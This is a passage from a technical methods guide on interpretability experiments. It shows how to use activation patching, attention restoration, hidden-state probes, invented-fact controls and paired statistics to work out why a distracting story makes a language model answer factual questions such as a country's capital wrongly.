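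Vig and colleagues applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2. They changed a pronoun in a sentence, recorded the attention weights, and inserted those weights while the model processed the original sentence. In GPT-2 Small, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them.

Activation patching more often replaces a head's whole output, which would make this experiment harder to interpret because the output depends on both where the head attends and what information it finds there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patched component includes the effects of everything the model computed before it in the other run. If the framing had blocked recall of Berlin, a head output from the filler prompt could restore it even if attention had never fallen. Changing only the attention weights leaves the information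 at each position in that layer unchanged, so it doesn't directly bring in the missing information. The experimenter should still check the question's hidden states, because changing attention in an early layer can alter them in later ones.

Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching. Copying attention from the filler prompt into the framing prompt tests whether restoring normal attention is sufficient to recover the correct answer. Copying it in the other direction tests whether normal attention is necessary for that answer. The results can differ when more than one head is involved. If the model needs two heads to work together, restoring one may do nothing, while disrupting either causes a failure. If either head is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but disrupting one may have no effect.

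*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the effects in the two directions measures an interaction with the rest of the model. In an invented example, "Berlin" has a logit 6 higher than "Munich" after filler but only 1 higher after the framing. Restoring attention after the framing raises the lead from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Imposing the framing's attention pattern on the filler prompt lowers the lead from 6 to 5, a loss of 1. The interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. Here, low attention to the question does little harm by itself but much more when the framing also supplies a rival answer.

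This interaction tends to be larger when the two prompts differ more. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that both directions gave almost identical rankings of the heads (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For a task with larger differences between prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell as low as 0.15. A story and a list of random words differ in nearly every token, so the experimenter should test both directions. A version of the story that replaces "Munich" with an invented place name would be a closer comparison.

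The comparison prompt should contain real text. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared replacing a key word with a similar one and adding random noise to the model's representation of that word. In a factual recall test on GPT-2 XL, the highest patching effects were two to five times as large with noise. In GPT-2 Small, heads that normally gave the correct name 58% of their attention gave it 26% under noise, and gave 21% to another name. So noise disrupted the heads' normal operation as well as removing the information under study.

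### Looking for the answer in the hidden states

The experimenter also looks for "Berlin" in the hidden states, at the position of "Germany" and at the last position. If the answer is readable at "Germany" after filler but not after the framing, the framing probably blocked recall. If it is readable at "Germany" in both prompts but weak at the last position after the framing, the model probably failed to retrieve it from the question. If it appears at the last position and then disappears in later layers, this suggests that other outputs competed with it or that the model interpreted the task differently.

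Minder and colleagues, who identified the direction that controls whether a model answers from context or prior knowledge, found layers that removed an answer in this way. They took a prompt that told the model to follow the context and, over a range of layers, replaced its attention outputs with those from a prompt that told the model to ignore the context. This made the stored answer readable in the hidden states. They then searched for later layers that suppressed this answer and replaced the attention outputs of those layers too.

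Since a readable answer may go unused, this step can support the intervention on attention but not replace it.

### Including facts the model does not know

The experiment needs to include questions whose answers the model doesn't have, as a positive control for missing knowledge. Without them, the experimenter can't tell whether the tests would detect a real loss of knowledge. Questions about invented villages are the simplest choice, but a model may process an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one such as "Germany".

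Training two copies of a small open model on different sets of invented facts gives a better comparison. Only one copy learns each fact, and the experimenter can ask both copies about it in exactly the same words. Removing the framing or restoring attention should bring back the answer only in the copy that learned the fact. The experimenter should check that both copies learned their facts equally well and performed similarly on other tasks.

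This control also helps check the measurements. If a probe finds the answer in the copy that never learned it, the probe has probably learned the answer from its own training examples. If restoring attention improves multiple-choice scores on unknown facts, the intervention is helping the model guess.

Another possible control is a model with certain facts trained out, but its failures are harder to interpret because the training may have stopped the model from stating a fact without removing it from the weights. The experimenter should try other wordings and multiple-choice questions, and examine the hidden states, before counting the fact as missing. Even if none of these tests detects the fact, some trace of it may remain.

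For facts supplied in the prompt, deleting the sentence that states the fact gives a clear case of missing information.

### Predictions of the six explanations

The table assumes that the model should answer from stored knowledge and that only one explanation applies. Its entries describe accuracy unless the column refers to attention or hidden states.

| Explanation | Filler replaces framing | Framing after task | Framing removed | Task restated at end | Attention share on question after framing | Attention share restored | Answer in hidden states after framing |
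|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention competition | Recovers | Stays low | Recovers | Improves | Falls | Recovers | Present at question, weak at last position |
| Output competition | Recovers | Stays low | Recovers | Little change | Little change | Little change if framing keeps its share | Present, but a rival scores higher |
| Blocked recall | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Little change | Little change | Little change | Missing at question |
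| Changed reading of the task | Usually recovers | Often stays low | Recovers | Improves | May fall | May improve | Often present but not expressed |
| Shortened reasoning | May stay low | Stays low | Recovers | Uncertain | Little change | Little change | May be missing until the model reasons |
| Loss of stored knowledge | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | No consistent change | Stays low | Missing |

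Removing the framing restores accuracy under every explanation except loss of stored knowledge. This test is a useful check that the model still has the fact, but it can't identify which of the other five explanations is correct. Replacing the framing with filler has much the same weakness, although it helps exclude length as the cause.

Restating the task would help whether the early context competes for attention or changes how the model reads the task, because a second copy of the question can attract attention and also makes the task clearer. An instruction to answer from general knowledge is a slightly better test of a changed reading, but it can also redirect attention.

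Moving the framing is most useful for identifying blocked recall. The best evidence for attention competition is three results together: the question's share of attention falls, restoring that share brings back the answer, and the answer was available at the question all along. The same results can occur when the framing changes how the model reads the question, if that change works by reducing attention to the question.

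### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter selects 100 questions that the model can answer and obtains the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 95 |
| Framing | 60 |
| Framing, with attention to the question restored in the chosen heads | 85 |
| Framing, with the same change in random heads | 62 |

The framing lowers the score by 35 points, and restoring attention recovers 25 of them. The same intervention on random heads recovers 2 points, so about 23 are specific to the chosen heads, or 66% of the original loss. The 10 points not recovered could be due to heads that the experimenter missed, damage from the intervention, or another cause.

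This result supports a causal role for attention. The framing, the question and the model's weights stayed the same, but changing where a particular set of heads attended corrected many of the answers, and changing other heads did not. Loss of knowledge can't explain the recovered answers, and blocked recall is an unlikely explanation if the question's hidden states also stayed the same.

Correcting the answer by raising attention to the question doesn't prove that a loss of attention caused the error. Suppose the framing adds 5 to the logit of "Munich" without changing attention to the question. Raising that attention could still correct the answer by adding 6 to the logit of "Berlin". The experimenter can exclude this possibility by confirming that the question's share of attention fell after the framing, and then restoring it only to the level measured with filler in place of the framing.

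Even then, something else may have caused attention to fall. The story might lead the model to treat the question as a reading exercise and therefore attend to it less. Restoring attention would then correct the answer by reversing that effect. To test this, the experimenter could keep the story but add a sentence saying that it is unrelated to the question. If both attention and accuracy recovered, this explanation would become more likely, though the new sentence could also affect attention directly.

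The experimenter should also reduce attention in the filler prompt to the lower share measured with the framing. A fall from 95 to 70 correct answers would show that low attention can cause errors without the story. If the number stayed at 95, low attention might matter only when the story also supplies a rival, or other attention heads might be compensating. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup components made up for about 70% of a disrupted component's contribution.

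### Paired results and repeated selection

Every question appears in every condition, so the analysis should compare results question by question. Suppose restoring attention corrected 27 wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. McNemar's test, which Liu used to compare MMLU accuracy with and without hidden filler, uses only the 29 answers that changed. If the intervention had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in a million experiments.

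The comparison with random heads matters more. Suppose the model answered 25 questions correctly only with the chosen heads and two only with the random heads. The 23-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 32 points. Even if the 35-point loss were exact, the chosen heads could have recovered anywhere from about 40% to 91% of it.

One random set of heads may be unusually good or bad, so the experimenter should test many. If the chosen set were no different from 19 random sets, it would have a 5% chance of doing better than all of them. The experimenter must also choose the heads using separate questions, because a search on the test questions could select heads that helped on those questions only by chance.

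Regression to the mean can return if the experimenter tests the intervention only on the 40 questions that the model got wrong after the framing. Suppose the model samples its answers and has a 60% chance of getting each question right after the framing. Running those 40 prompts again without the intervention would produce about 24 correct answers. Reporting results for all 100 questions avoids this problem.

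Questions about the same kind of fact may also fail together. If 50 of the 100 questions ask for capitals, treating them as 50 independent tests exaggerates the certainty of the result. The analysis should account for these groups and for the many prompts that share the same framing.

### Ceiling effects and damage from the intervention

A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right after filler can gain at most five more. If raising attention adds 25 correct answers after the framing but only two after filler, that limit may explain part of the difference. Accuracy can also hide a loss, because the lead of "Berlin" over "Munich" could fall from 6 to 1 without changing any answers.

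Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the two logits, which can show changes that accuracy misses. Zhang and Nanda also prefer this difference to probability. Measuring probability can hardly reveal a component that makes the correct answer less likely when that answer's probability is already near zero.

Damage to the model can look like recovery when measured by the logit difference. Suppose the framing gives "Munich" a logit of 12 and "Berlin" 10. An intervention that damages the model might reduce both to 3. Berlin's logit minus Munich's would then rise from −2 to 0, even though the model had become less able to give either answer. The experimenter should therefore report each logit, along with accuracy and the share of unusable responses.

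The experimenter can check for other side effects by applying the intervention to filler prompts, ordinary text and questions about the story. If the intervention improves general-knowledge answers but prevents the model from answering questions about the story, it has probably made the model ignore context in general.

The combined effect of several attention heads may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Ablating all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name less than ablating only the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. The experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of the chosen set directly instead of adding the effects of single heads.

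Causal conclusions also depend on assumptions that studies often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) identifies three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, the intervention doesn't activate a dormant route, and the measure reflects the behaviour of interest. The worked example would need the first assumption to claim that attention explains the entire loss, but not to show that attention plays some part. Activating a dormant route is a more serious problem, because the intervention could then correct the answer through a route the model never uses after filler.

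### Testing closed models

Outside researchers can still run every test that changes only the prompt on a closed model. If accuracy recovers when the framing comes after the question, blocked recall becomes more plausible. If the service reports reasoning tokens, they can also check whether the framing shortened the model's reasoning.

Wrong answers provide further evidence. In the Munich example, a reply of "Munich" suggests output competition, while "The story does not say" suggests a changed reading. The experimenter should define these categories of error before seeing the results.

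A closed-model test can also vary the framing's apparent purpose separately from its resemblance to the question. For example, the same story could be labelled "Source for the answer" or "Unrelated story", and set in either Munich or an invented town. If changing the label had a large effect, that would favour a changed reading. A large effect from changing the town's name under both labels would favour some form of competition, but it wouldn't distinguish attention competition from output competition.

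The experimenter should alternate the conditions within the same period, since a provider may update a model during the test. Running the same prompts on an open model can suggest a mechanism, but two models can make the same errors for different reasons. To confirm attention competition in the closed model, its developer or someone else with access to its weights would have to run the intervention.
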